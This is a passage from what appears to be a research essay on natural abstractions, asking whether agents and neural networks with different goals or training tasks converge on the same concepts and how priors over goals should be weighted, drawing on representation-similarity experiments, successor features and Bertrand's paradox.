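Wentworth answered that agents can't freely choose what to track, because their observations determine which states they can tell apart and they can only decide what further information to discard. The motion of the gas is also chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow quickly. The agent would need extremely precise measurements to predict the particle's later position better than pressure, volume and temperature allow.

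Suppose an error in the particle's position grows tenfold with every collision. An agent that can locate the particle to within a billionth of the container's width loses track of it after nine collisions. Measuring the position ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only one collision.

Soto and Wentworth seem to have meant different things by a summary. In Wentworth's sense, pressure, volume and temperature are a good summary because nothing else the agent can measure improves its prediction. But if the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the container, nothing the agent can measure improves on a prediction from the container's size and shape alone, so an agent that cares only about the particle can forget the pressure without loss. Chaos prevents it from finding a better abstraction than pressure, but doesn't give it a reason to track pressure.

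Wentworth acknowledged an extreme case of this. If the agent cares only about the tenth binary digit of the particle's position, it can't do better than its initial guess, so it doesn't need any abstraction.

Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer. Agents with different senses can tell different states apart, so they may arrive at different summaries. If we define a summary relative to one variable that the agent wants to predict, the summary may also depend on the agent's goal. Wentworth agreed with all of this.

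A commenter argued that the world still restricts which abstractions are good. Pressure, for example, influences other things a lot, whereas the point that divides the American population in half influences them very little. Soto replied that this is circular, because we have to decide which other things count before we can measure influence on them. Counting all possible partitions doesn't help, because any partition affects as many of them as any other does. The ugly duckling theorem shows the same problem with counting shared properties.

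### Agents that learn their goals late

Wentworth's further argument, like his repair of the Good Regulator theorem, relies on agents that learn their goals late and so have to track many abstractions. He expects any AI that is both dangerous and highly useful to be such an agent. It would probably track most general properties of humans, but not those of particular people.

Soto added that agents like this can overcome the limits of their senses. People can't see infrared light, but they have built thermal cameras. If somebody's survival depended on the position of an electron, people would have a reason to measure it. Agents that start with different senses may still end up with similar abstractions if they keep extending what they can detect, although Soto allowed that the starting point might have some lasting effect.

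In this argument, the distribution over goals belongs to a single agent. Its weights describe what that agent expects to have to do, rather than how common different agents are. The agent can learn what to expect from its environment, but agents in different environments may still learn different weights.

Suppose two robots each see an object before they learn how to sort it, and each can store only one bit about it. The first works in a warehouse and has to sort by size 80% of the time, by colour 15% and by parity 5%. The second works in a paint shop and has to sort by colour 80% of the time, by size 15% and by parity 5%. The first should store the size and the second the colour, and each will be right 90% of the time. They share no abstraction, even though both learn their goals only after seeing the object. If they could store two bits, both would store everything.

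A commenter on the exchange objected that real agents are short of capacity in this way, so a bounded agent learns only the small subset of natural abstractions that helps with its actual goals. Two agents that could adopt the same intermediate goals won't learn the same abstractions unless they actually adopt those goals. The commenter thought the gas was a misleading example because it has only one natural abstraction, with no useful levels in between, while a realistic situation may have a huge number of them at many levels of detail.

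If there were 1,000 natural abstractions and each agent learned 50 of them at random, two agents would share 2.5 on average. If 40 of the 50 were abstractions every agent needed, they would share at least 40. Wentworth expects something like the second case, but whether it holds depends on how widely useful the most useful abstractions are, which neither he nor the commenter tried to measure.

The commenter also doubted that agents can always pick up an unfamiliar abstraction when they need it. Some abstractions can be understood only after learning the simpler ones they build on, and a bounded agent might take too long to learn those. An AI's final goal might therefore be hard for people to understand even if the AI shares most of our everyday concepts. This would be a problem for Wentworth's plan to retarget the AI's search, since people would probably have to identify the old target to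 know what to overwrite.

### States that depend on the goal

Some cognitive scientists give goals a much larger role. Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, propose that an agent's goal determines which situations it treats as the same. For example, we sort the objects around us by whether we can eat them when we are hungry, and by whether they can produce heat when we are cold.

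In their formal definition, an *experience* is a finite sequence of observations and actions, o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ. H is the set of all experiences, and Δ(H) is the set of all probability distributions over them. A goal g is a ranking of these distributions. If the agent likes distributions A and B equally, we write A ~_g B. The agent's *telic states* (from the Greek *telos*, meaning end or purpose) are the groups of distributions that it likes equally:

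S_g = Δ(H) / ~_g

Two ways of behaving lead to the same telic state if the agent has no preference between their results.

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) describe someone who can walk to a park by six routes. If the walker only wants to get there, the six routes form a single telic state. If the walker also wants coffee, the routes form two states, those that pass the café and those that don't. Amir and colleagues argue that agents construct such states instead of discovering them, although the environment limits which experiences are possible.

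On this view, even the variables of physics reflect a purpose. Amir and colleagues note that a pendulum's angle and angular velocity describe it well for physicists and engineers because they want to predict and control it. Natural latents similarly suit agents that want to predict one part of the world from another. Amir and colleagues doubt that prediction and control explain all behaviour, since people and other animals also play and create things for their own sake.

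Amir and colleagues applied the framework in 2024 to rats that smelled an odour and then chose between two wells of sugar water, one of which gave more water or gave it sooner. They described each rat's goal with three weights, for larger amounts, shorter delays and the right-hand side. The weights for amount and delay were significantly larger than those fitted to simulated rats that chose at random. One rat's reaction times were also related to its telic state, but not consistently to how many trials it had completed.

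This suggests that goals can help explain behaviour, but it only weakly tests whether goals *create* an animal's states. The researchers chose the three features in advance, and a rat could behave similarly if it represented the wells without reference to goals and then preferred the better one.

In this framework, agents share all their telic states if they are indifferent between the same things, even if they want opposite outcomes. For example, someone who wants to avoid the café sorts the six routes into the same two groups as someone who wants coffee, but with the preference reversed.

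Telic states are also groups of possible experiences, not a description of the environment. To plan a route past the café, the walker has to know which streets lead there, and someone trying to avoid the café would need to know much the same thing. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment, and set aside the question of how it learns one. That model could contain natural latents even if the agent's goal determines how it sorts the routes.

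## Do systems trained on different tasks form the same abstractions?

Someone who wants to walk past the café and someone who wants to avoid it could both use the same street map, but whether they would is another question. Researchers can test a version of it by training neural networks on different tasks and comparing their *representations*, the patterns of internal activity that different inputs produce.

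*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained in different ways are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One explanation it offers, the *multitask hypothesis*, is that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks at once than for a few, so networks that learn many tasks are more likely to end up with similar representations.

### A claim about a set of tasks

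Part of the hypothesis is true by definition. A representation that is good enough for ten tasks is also good enough for any nine of them, so adding a task cannot make any new representation adequate.

In the four-object world, there are 15 ways to sort the objects into groups. Four of these let an agent always guess an object's size correctly, since the big objects can be together or apart, and so can the small ones. Four also work for colour, and four for parity. The only grouping that works for more than one feature keeps every object separate. An agent that has to know size and colour must therefore sort the objects in the same way as one that has to know colour and parity.

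The number of tasks matters less than how they differ. The sixteen jobs that depend on size, from packing to stacking, allow the same four ways of sorting as just one of them. Capacity also matters, because an agent with room for only two groups has to compromise between features. The hypothesis is therefore about particular sets of tasks and about systems with enough capacity to do all of them.

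A training task is also only a proxy for a goal. A network that learns to calculate distances may have no goals, and many goals can be compatible with the same behaviour in training. Experiments with different tasks are evidence about agents with different goals only if goals shape representations in roughly the way training tasks do.

### One map and seven tasks

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) tested the hypothesis in a world with a known structure, a flat map of 5,075 real cities. Each city is identified by a random number unrelated to its location. The networks receive only questions about the numbered cities and the answers, for example that cities 865 and 4879 are 769 units apart.

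Park trained small transformers, the type of network used in large language models, on different combinations of seven tasks involving cities. Five tasks are to calculate the distance between two cities, the compass direction from one to the other, an angle of a triangle of cities, the area of such a triangle, and the perimeter of a larger shape. The other two are to determine whether a city lies inside a shape formed by other cities and whether two lines between cities cross.

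Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in visibly different ways depending on the task. The distance task produced thread-like structures, the angle task a two-dimensional sheet, the compass direction task separate clusters, and the inside task a diffuse cloud. Networks trained only on the crossing-lines task failed to learn it, but networks could learn it when they were also trained on any of the other tasks.

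Park compared the networks using *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each pair of cities, this method measures how similar a network's responses to the two cities are, then compares these similarities between the two networks. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly enlarging a network's whole arrangement of cities doesn't change it.

| Networks compared | CKA in the fifth of six layers |
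|---|---|
| Trained on one task each, not counting crossing | As low as 0.48 |
| Trained on two tasks each, different pairs of tasks | Always above 0.84 |
| Trained on the same two tasks from different random starting points | At least 0.89 |

Networks can form similar representations without sharing a task. Among networks with no tasks in common, the average CKA rose sharply when each network was trained on two tasks instead of one, then levelled off with more tasks at about 0.85 in the later layers. One network might have been trained only on distances and triangle areas and another only on perimeters and insides, yet they arranged the cities in similar ways.

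This is good evidence for the multitask hypothesis, but in a world that favors it, because the answers to all seven tasks depend on the same two coordinates and one map is enough for all of them. Park could also recover the coordinates accurately from networks trained on any single task except crossing. These networks already contained much the same information, and learning a second task mainly changed how they arranged it.

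Distances alone fit any rotated or mirrored copy of the map, and compass directions alone fit any enlarged copy. Together they determine the map except for its position on the page. But this can't explain the higher CKA scores, because CKA ignores rotation, mirroring and enlargement.

Natural abstractions are supposed to describe what agents leave out as well as what they keep. A harder test would give each city several unrelated properties, such as its climate and its main language, and train different networks on tasks about different properties. Those networks would be more like the agents that store size and those that store colour.

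The amount of data may also explain the convergence. Every network saw 42 million examples in total, but each task had only a million different ones, so a network trained on two tasks saw twice as many different examples as a single-task network. Park attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks, since the single-task networks also became accurate and their representations settled early in training. Training a network on two million different examples of one task would test this more directly.

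### When a shared map doesn't help

Park then took a network trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on 100 invented "Atlantis" cities in the Atlantic Ocean. If the network used one map for everything, learning the cities' locations through one task should have helped it with the others. Training on angles did help with all the other tasks, but training on distances helped with none.

Park calls distance a *divergent* task because networks trained on it alone had the representations least similar to the rest. Distance also interfered with other tasks. When networks learned about Atlantis through two tasks, every combination that did clearly worse than the more helpful task alone included distance. In those combinations, errors in recovering the new cities' positions were nearly ten times as large.

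A network that had learned about Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as anywhere else, so the ocean location wasn't the cause. The problem also persisted in a network with about four times as many parameters. Park suggests that training on distance stores the new cities outside the shared map, but he has not identified the mechanism and describes the evidence as correlational.

This matters for plans that rely on finding a human concept inside an AI. Researchers might use a shared abstraction to interpret what a network has learned so far, but with further training the network could still learn things without using that abstraction.

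### The same maze, learned in two ways

Two networks can form different representations even when they learn the same task. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks, both of which learned to solve a maze from earlier research on mice. The networks saw the maze from above and were identical except for their output layers. One learned with DQN, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The other learned with PPO, which directly adjusts the probability of choosing each action and estimates future reward only as an aid.

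Suppose an agent has to reach the top-right square of a two-by-two grid. The top-left and bottom-right squares are equivalent in that each is one step from the goal, and swapping "up" and "right" turns one into the other. But the agent should go right from the top-left square and up from the bottom-right. An agent that estimates future reward can treat these squares alike, while an agent that only has to choose its next move must tell them apart.

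In the maze, the DQN network represented positions similarly when they were equivalent in this sense, while the PPO network did so when they had the same best move. About 30% of all pairs of positions share a best move, and only 5% of those pairs are also equivalent, so the PPO network's pattern isn't a by-product of grouping equivalent positions.

DQN and PPO also differ in how they collect data, because DQN reuses old experience and PPO learns from its current behaviour. To test whether this explains the difference in their representations, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network on a smaller maze with a method that estimates future reward, like DQN, but learns from current behaviour, like PPO. It formed the same kind of representation as the DQN network, which suggests that the difference comes from what each method learns rather than how it collects data.

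The researchers found the same pattern, though less strongly, in the video game Pong and in a pole-balancing task. They also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, written descriptions of the maze. Its representations grouped positions by best move however the researchers described the maze. But the representations grouped equivalent positions more than depth in the maze would explain only when the researchers drew the maze as a tree, not when they listed its connections. The abstractions found in a single trained model can therefore depend on how researchers describe the task to it.

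The message game from the earlier sections can't produce a result like this, because its agents always find the best abstraction for their goal, however they learn. But a network with spare capacity can do a task well with many different representations, and the learning method helps determine which one it gets. So even if we knew the right distribution over goals, we might still need to know how the agents learned.

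However, the experiment measured which positions the networks represented similarly, and a network can represent two positions similarly and still distinguish them. The PPO network may still encode the distance to the goal. There is some evidence that the difference between the DQN and PPO representations matters in practice. When Halvagal and colleagues transferred networks between Atari games, earlier training usually helped the DQN networks but mostly gave the PPO networks no benefit or made them worse. They ran each case only three times, and they describe the link between representations and transfer as a correlation.

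### Choosing features before knowing the reward

Some engineers have to decide which abstractions an agent should have before anyone has chosen its goal. They want an agent to explore an environment once and then pursue any reward it is given, without learning the environment again. One method uses *successor features*. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) starts by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features:

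reward = w₁ · φ₁ + w₂ · φ₂ + … + w_d · φ_d

Each feature φ is a number that depends on what the agent does and what happens. Before it receives a reward, the agent learns how much of each feature to expect in the future after each action. When the reward arrives, the agent works out the weights w and uses them to combine its forecasts.

The 2016 paper points out that this formula can represent any reward exactly, because one of the features can be that reward. This parallels the result that every partition is the best of its size for some goal. An agent with a fixed number of features can't represent every reward, so someone has to choose which features to include.

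Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, defines the best features as those that give the highest expected return over a prior on rewards. To make the problem manageable, he assumes that a strong penalty keeps the agent close to a reference way of behaving. If T is the strength of the penalty, the agent's gain over the reference behaviour is approximately

[ ‖Q‖² − ‖Q̂ − Q‖² ] / (2T(1 − γ))

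Q is the expected total future reward after each action if the agent otherwise follows the reference behaviour, and Q̂ is the agent's estimate of Q from the features. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. The double bars measure how much a quantity differs between actions available in the same state.

Suppose a robot picks up one of our four objects and the task then ends, so γ doesn't matter. By default it picks at random. Its reward is a times the object's size, plus b times its colour, plus c times its parity, where each feature is +1 or −1. If the robot has only the size feature, its estimate of the reward is a times the size, and the formula gives a gain of a²/(2T). The best single feature is therefore the one whose weight has the highest average square under the prior. If that average is 9 for size and 1 for the other two, size is the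 best feature. If all three averages are equal, the three features are equally good.

So the best features can depend on the prior. But Ollivier also found an unexpected agreement. He compared three generic priors:

- The agent has to reach a randomly chosen state.
- Every state and action has a random Gaussian reward.
- A random number of rewards, of random size and sign, are scattered around the environment.

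All three priors lead to the same best features. In the formula, the gain depends on the square of the reward, which suggests why this is possible. Two priors lead to the same features if they give the same averages for squared rewards and for products of rewards in different places, even if typical rewards look very different. The prior that favours size gives different averages from a neutral one.

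With any of the three generic priors, the environment determines which features are best. Ollivier shows that the best features are the rewards that create the largest differences in value between actions, relative to the size of the rewards themselves. This resembles the vending machine example, where a neutral measure over goals could still favour one abstraction because of how the world worked.

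The result also depends on the reference behaviour and the discount factor. In a deterministic environment, an agent that values the distant future should use features that capture long-range information about rewards, while a very short-sighted agent should use features that capture local detail. For example, a far-sighted delivery robot might need to know which district it is in, while a very short-sighted one might need to know what is within reach. The two robots could benefit from different abstractions even if they had the same prior over rewards.

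These results are approximations that become accurate as the penalty grows, and it is unclear how well they describe agents that depart far from the reference behaviour. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, shows that one can train features directly for average performance under several priors, including random noise, rewards that vary smoothly over time, scattered rewards and mixtures of these. He notes that training for average performance on future tasks requires knowing or assuming how those tasks are distributed. He also finds that using only dense Gaussian rewards tends to produce narrow features. Seemingly neutral priors can therefore have drawbacks in practice, and mixing several may be a sensible precaution.

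### Similarity without learning

Most of the evidence that real AI models converge comes from comparing their representations. The models in these comparisons often have similar architectures and training data, either of which could make their representations look alike.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) studied 16 language models from eight families, using 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Training made the models less alike as measured by CKA, which compares models' internal representations. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights.

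An untrained model hasn't learned any concepts, so a high score can't show that two models share them. A plausible explanation is that networks pass on similarities in their inputs. Two problems that share most of their words tend to produce similar activity in any network of this type, whatever its weights.

The exact size of the gap is hard to interpret, because the trained models' scores range from about zero at the input layer to 0.944 in the middle layers. But the overlap was also higher between untrained models (0.592) than between trained ones (0.435) on a different measure, based on which problems a model represents most similarly.

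Architecture is a less convincing explanation of Park's main result. All of those networks had the same architecture, so it can't explain why their similarity increased when they learned a second task. The city numbers were also random, so they contained no information about geography. The comparison between one task and two is therefore more informative than the 0.85 alone.

### Similar inputs, different answers

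Usama and Chang also looked at where in the models the similarity occurs. They split each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models process problems in similar ways at first, then diverge as they produce their answers.

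Even shared information may have little effect on what a model does. A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct could do so for another model with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the classifier relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the problem set. If a natural abstraction is one that many agents *use*, finding the same information in two models is not enough to show that they share one.

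One result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that models become similar by understanding the same reality. The models were more alike on problems that most of them failed, with an average CKA of 0.897 on problems that at most four of 14 models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones.

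Usama and Chang suggest that this is because few methods of calculation give the right answer, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, whereas there may be many ways to answer a question about science or common sense. The multitask hypothesis also attributes convergence to a shortage of alternatives. Usama and Chang proposed their explanation after seeing the results, and they note that it needs independent testing.

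### Learning from the same people

Shared data is harder to rule out. Usama and Chang cite a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that overlap in datasets and in tasks causes models to have similar representations. Language models learn from text people wrote, much of it on the same websites. Image models learn from photographs people took of things that interested them. A language model and an image model can both form a concept of a car because people drive cars, photograph them and write about them. That shared concept doesn't show that an agent with no connection to people would need it.

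Adding more kinds of data only partly solves this problem. Satellite images, medical scans and protein measurements would cover much more of the world, but people also designed the instruments that collect them and chose what to measure. We could learn more by comparing a model trained on human text with one trained only on, for example, particle simulations. If they shared abstractions that neither their data nor their architecture could explain, that would be much stronger evidence of convergence. We would learn less if their abstractions didn't match, because a model whose training data contains nothing like a car has had no opportunity to form the concept.

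### Agents that predict the same world

Systems may form the same abstractions because they have to predict the same environment, whatever their goals. An agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain information about how its environment works, but two agents could store that information in different ways. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) asks, without reference to goals, when systems that make nearly the same predictions must also have a similar internal structure.

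A *transducer* is a simple model of a system with hidden states. It receives an action as input, produces an observation and moves to a new hidden state, all according to fixed probabilities. Two transducers can make the same predictions with different states. For example, a device that alternates between 0 and 1 needs only two states, but a version with four states, two of them duplicates, makes the same predictions. Merging the duplicates leaves two states. If all the transducers that make the same predictions simplified to a single one, they would have a common core.

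Cifuentes proves that transducers that make the same predictions don't, in general, have to share a structure. There is a simple set of predictions for which no transducer is a simplification of all the others, even when large errors are allowed.

The result is more positive for *linear* transducers, whose state is a vector that changes through matrix multiplication. If a set of predictions needs only finitely many dimensions, its smallest linear transducer is unique, apart from the choice of coordinates. If another system's predictions differ from these by at most ε, and ε is small enough, one can translate that system's smallest linear transducer into the first with an error of at most 2Γε, where Γ depends only on the first set of predictions.

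This is more realistic than requiring identical predictions, as the theorem about Alice and Bob's natural latents does, because real models learn from slightly different data. But both systems must have the same actions and observations, and the guarantee covers only the smallest linear transducers, which a network with spare capacity may not use. Cifuentes argues that linear transducers suit neural networks, but notes that no experiment has yet found them there. Researchers could test the idea by training networks on data from known linear transducers and looking for those transducers inside the networks.

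Researchers have found some evidence of *predictive* transducers in transformers. The hidden state of a predictive transducer contains nothing useful for prediction beyond what can be inferred from past actions and observations. Each set of predictions has a unique smallest predictive transducer too, but a tiny change in the predictions can greatly alter its structure.

Two processes can lead to almost the same predictions on average but need different states. For example, one coin is always fair, and another is fair unless its first ten tosses all land heads, after which it always lands heads. This happens in only one out of 1,024 sequences on average, so the predictions for the two coins are almost the same. The fair coin needs only one state, which gives heads a probability of 1/2. The other coin also needs a state that gives heads a probability of 1. Requiring 20 heads instead of ten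 makes the difference between the coins about a thousand times rarer, but the gap between these two probabilities is still 1/2.

Cifuentes restores convergence by comparing predictions after every possible history, however unlikely. This gives ten heads in a row the same importance as any other history. Training usually gives more weight to common histories because they appear in the data much more often than rare ones. Two networks could therefore make almost identical predictions on their training data and still have different internal states for histories that hardly ever occurred in it.

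## Is any distribution over goals privileged?

Networks learn mostly from histories that are common in their training data, so it is natural for researchers to weight histories by how often they appear there. There is no similar record of how common each possible goal is, so those weights would have to come from somewhere else. One long-standing suggestion is to base them on our ignorance of which goals are more common.

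### Random chords and random goals

Orbit counting relies on the principle of indifference, but there can be several ways to treat possibilities as equally likely. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this in the late 1880s with the problem of how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

- If we choose the two ends of the chord at random, the answer is 1/3. With one end at a corner of the triangle, the other has to land on the third of the circumference opposite.
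- If we choose the chord's distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2, because the distance has to be less than half the radius.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random, the answer is 1/4. The midpoint has to fall inside a circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

The same thing happens with goals. In the discussion of bits, signal A reveals the answer 60% of the time and signal B is right 90% of the time. Suppose we know only that acting wrongly is between one and nine times as bad for an agent as wrongly failing to act. The agent should then act only if it is sure enough that acting is right, and the threshold rises from 50% to 90% as the ratio rises from one to nine. The agent does better with B if the ratio is below 3, a threshold of 75%, and better with A if it is higher.

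| What we spread evenly | Share of agents that do better with B |
|---|---|
| How sure the agent must be, from 50% to 90% | 62.5% |
| The logarithm of the cost ratio | 50% |
| The cost ratio, from 1 to 9 | 25% |

So most agents prefer B, or most prefer A, or they divide equally, and each result treats our ignorance evenly on some scale.

### Jaynes's straws

Jaynes (1973) argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* that Bertrand's question has one right answer. He agreed that it is dangerous to declare events equally likely by intuition, so he applied indifference to whole problems instead. Bertrand doesn't say which way the observer is facing, how big the circle is or where it is, so if the question has an answer, it can't depend on any of these.

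Turning the circle rules out none of the three answers. Resizing it rules out 1/3, because chords with evenly spread ends on one circle don't have evenly spread ends on a smaller circle inside it. The probability must then be (1/2)^q for some positive number q, which allows both 1/2 (when q is 1) and 1/4 (when q is 2). To find q, Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto the floor and moving the circle slightly. The same straws have to give the same distribution of chords on both circles, which is possible only if q is 1, so the probability is 1/2.

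Jaynes and a colleague tested this by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the results of 128 successful tosses closely matched his prediction. He explained that any other distribution would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and that someone who struggles to hit the circle isn't skilled enough to produce such a difference.

However, the argument depends on using straws to draw the chords. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derives all three of Bertrand's answers from the same three symmetries. Suppose we throw a dart and draw the chord that has the dart at its midpoint. If we move the circle, the dart stays where it is and the chord changes, whereas a straw would stay where it is and the chord's midpoint would change. The symmetries then require the dart to be equally likely to land anywhere in the circle, so the answer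 is 1/4. Spinning a needle once to choose a point on the circumference and again to choose the chord's direction gives 1/3. Drory concludes that we have to choose the procedure before we can say what the symmetries require.

*The Principles of Probability* (2025) goes further, taking indifference to require only that rotating the circle makes no difference. This requirement is compatible with every answer from 0 to 1.

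Jaynes identified a problem he couldn't solve. Given that a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, how likely is it to be at least three-quarters wine? The answer is 1/2 if we spread probability evenly over the proportion of wine, but 1/3 if we spread it evenly over the ratio of water to wine. Jaynes suggested that problems like this leave so much unspecified that no distribution can satisfy all the resulting symmetries.

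Goals seem closer to the wine example than to the straws. In the table above, we would have a reason to spread the logarithm of the cost ratio evenly if multiplying the ratio by a constant changed nothing important, but we don't know whether that's true. Orbit counting depends on a similar choice about which outcomes to list and which shuffles to allow. We can learn a lot from symmetry after making such a choice, but we can't use symmetry to make it.

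### Where does the randomness enter?

Shackel's *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* says that there are only two ways to solve Bertrand's puzzle, which are to argue that it combines several questions or that it is a single well-posed question. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends a unique answer, provided that we state the question unambiguously and apply indifference at the level where the randomising happens.

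Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, offers what he calls a partial solution, a similar rule that we should apply indifference to the facts that explain the others. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, discusses one of Huemer's examples, in which someone has created a conscious brain in one of four million possible physical states. Of these, 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. If we treat pain, pleasure and neutrality as equally likely, the brain has a one in three chance of being in pain. The chance falls to 2.5% if we instead treat the physical states as equally likely, which is more sensible because the physical state determines the feeling.

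For trained AI systems, this rule seems to count against spreading weight evenly over goals, because a goal is more like the feeling than the physical state. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* makes this objection, although it rejects the principle of indifference altogether. People who count possible goals often picture an AI with a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The essay argues that training is unlikely to build such a slot, because keeping the engine ready for every possible goal takes a lot of resources. It describes an AI's goal as our summary of its behaviour rather than the cause of that behaviour.

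The essay also gives an extreme example of how strongly training favors some functions that fit its data over others. A network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, although almost every function that fits those 992 gets nearly all the others wrong. The example doesn't show which goals training produces. An AI that did have a separate goal slot would also weaken the objection.

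Counting a network's parameter settings instead of its goals doesn't justify relying on indifference alone either. In the comments on the forum post *counting arguments in ai safety*, which applies Bertrand's puzzle to AI goals, one reader proposed considering every possible setting of a huge network's weights. The post's author found this more reasonable than counting goals, but supposed that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs. Legs are common anyway because natural selection doesn't favor all sequences equally.

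Engineers know the distribution of a network's starting weights because they choose it. But if we use that distribution to work out which goals training leads to, we are making a forecast rather than reasoning from ignorance.

### The measure as a forecast

*Natural Abstraction* would ideally use a forecast of an agent's goals as its measure. Unlike a measure based on indifference, a forecast can turn out to be wrong, and we can improve it by studying similar systems.

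Suppose we expect 80% of next year's sorting robots to sort by size, 15% by colour and 5% by parity. If a paint company then orders enough robots to make colour the most common task, we have to change the weights. But it would be odd to say that the order made colour the natural abstraction instead of size, since the objects haven't changed. The forecast also doesn't cover robots built a century from now, or by somebody else.

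Even for a single forecast, a distribution over one agent's goals may not be enough. Suppose a factory is about to build 1,000 robots that will sort objects by either size or colour. In one case, it will give them all the same task, and we think the two tasks are equally likely. In another, it will toss a coin for each robot. Any particular robot has a 50% chance of sorting by size in both cases, so a distribution over one robot's goals can't distinguish them. But all 1,000 robots will share an abstraction in the first case, while only about half will share any one abstraction in the second. To forecast how much agents will agree, we need a distribution over the goals of whole populations, including how closely their members' goals are related.

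We also have to decide whether to count copies or designs. If a developer runs a million copies of one AI and a thousand copies of another, the first has almost all the weight when we count copies but only half when we count designs. Counting copies makes sense if we're asking about the next AI system somebody will meet, but counting designs makes more sense if we're asking whether different ways of building an AI lead to the same abstractions.

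### How far can the weights move?

Often we trust a set of weights roughly but not exactly. We can then ask how wrong they could be without changing the verdict. Take the four-object world with weights of 0.80 for size, 0.15 for colour and 0.05 for parity. Let a fraction e of the total weight go to any goals at all, and keep the rest in the original proportions:

new weights = (1 − e) · (original weights) + e · (any weights)

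Statisticians call the resulting set of measures a contamination class. For a comparison of size with colour, the worst case is that all the moved weight goes to colour. Size then has 0.80(1 − e) and colour has 0.15(1 − e) + e, so size stays ahead as long as

0.65(1 − e) > e, which means e < 0.65/1.65, or about 39%.

The limit depends on exactly what we claim:

| Claim | True wherever the moved weight goes, if e is |
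|---|---|
| Size is the best thing to store for at least 75% of agents | at most 6.25% |
| Size is the best thing to store for more than half of agents | below 37.5% |
| Size is best for more agents than colour is | below 39.4% |
| Size is best for more agents than parity is | below 42.9% |

Size is the best thing to store for more agents than colour is, under every measure that keeps at least 61% of its weight in the proportions 80 to 15 to 5. Someone who prefers weights of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and someone who prefers 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 can both accept this without settling which weights are right, because the second set also meets this condition (with e at 37.5%). They would still disagree about whether *most* agents store size, since under the second set exactly half do.

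Average payoffs are this robust only if we limit the stakes. If every correct guess scores 1, size has a higher average payoff than colour until the same 39% of the weight has moved. But if the moved weight can go to a colour goal that scores 1,000 for a correct guess, the limit falls to about 0.065%, so a very rare agent with very high stakes can determine which abstraction has the higher average payoff.

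Widening the class makes a claim safer, but fewer claims hold across the whole class. If e is 100%, the class contains every measure, so only the comparisons that hold for every goal remain. The symmetric measures are another such class, so the theorems about permutations are robustness results too. Someone who trusts a symmetry but not the weights can use those theorems, while a contamination class is better for someone with approximate weights and no particular symmetry in mind.

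We still have to choose the starting weights and the value of e. If we start from equal weights, moving any weight to one feature puts it ahead, so no ranking of the three features is robust. We could instead ask whether a claim holds under *most* measures. The commenter on *counting arguments in ai safety* argued in this way that friendly goals are rare under almost any way of describing the possible goals, unless we build in very specific information. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments". This approach doesn't rank the features in the four-object world either, because if we treat all sets of three weights alike, each feature comes first equally often.

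A class of measures can also guide decisions. With e at 20%, the probability that a randomly chosen agent stores size is between 0.64 and 0.84. A cautious person could pay up to $0.64 for a ticket worth $1 if the agent stores size, sell one for $0.84 or more, and do neither at prices in between. The commenter objected that accepting or refusing bets already implies a probability, which is true for someone who always takes one side. The post's author described being reluctant to bet near even odds and more willing further away, which is closer to the cautious policy.

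Carnap spent decades looking for rules that would fix rational starting probabilities, and he came to a similar position. Bradley quotes him as saying that the choice is "not completely free but is restricted by certain boundaries". This seems the most reasonable position on goals too, at least when the claim is meant to be general. It requires defending the boundaries, which is easier than defending exact numbers.

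### Weights for a purpose

The purpose of a claim can also determine the weights. Imagine 100 robots, of which 80 sort by size, 15 by colour and 5 by parity. A company that sells size sensors should count each robot equally. An inspector has to work out what each robot is doing before it causes damage. If misunderstanding a colour robot causes ten times as much damage as misunderstanding any other, the inspector should use weights of 80 for size, 150 for colour and 5 for parity, which gives colour 64% of the total and size 34%.

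Changing the original weights to the inspector's requires e to be about 57%, well past the 39% limit. So a claim can be quite robust to mistakes about how common the goals are and still fail for somebody with a different purpose. The company and the inspector still agree on how many robots store each feature, and each is right about which concept to learn first for its own purpose.

People can pick a purpose to get the answer they want. They could count only helpful household robots to conclude that AI systems will share human concepts, or only systems with strange goals to conclude the opposite. Stating the purpose before working out the result would help prevent this.

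The choice among the other approaches often depends on the purpose. Someone planning to inspect a particular AI needs a forecast of that AI's goals, weighted by what is at stake. No single forecast covers agents in general, so a claim that an abstraction is natural for them needs a class of measures over goals.

### Natural kinds

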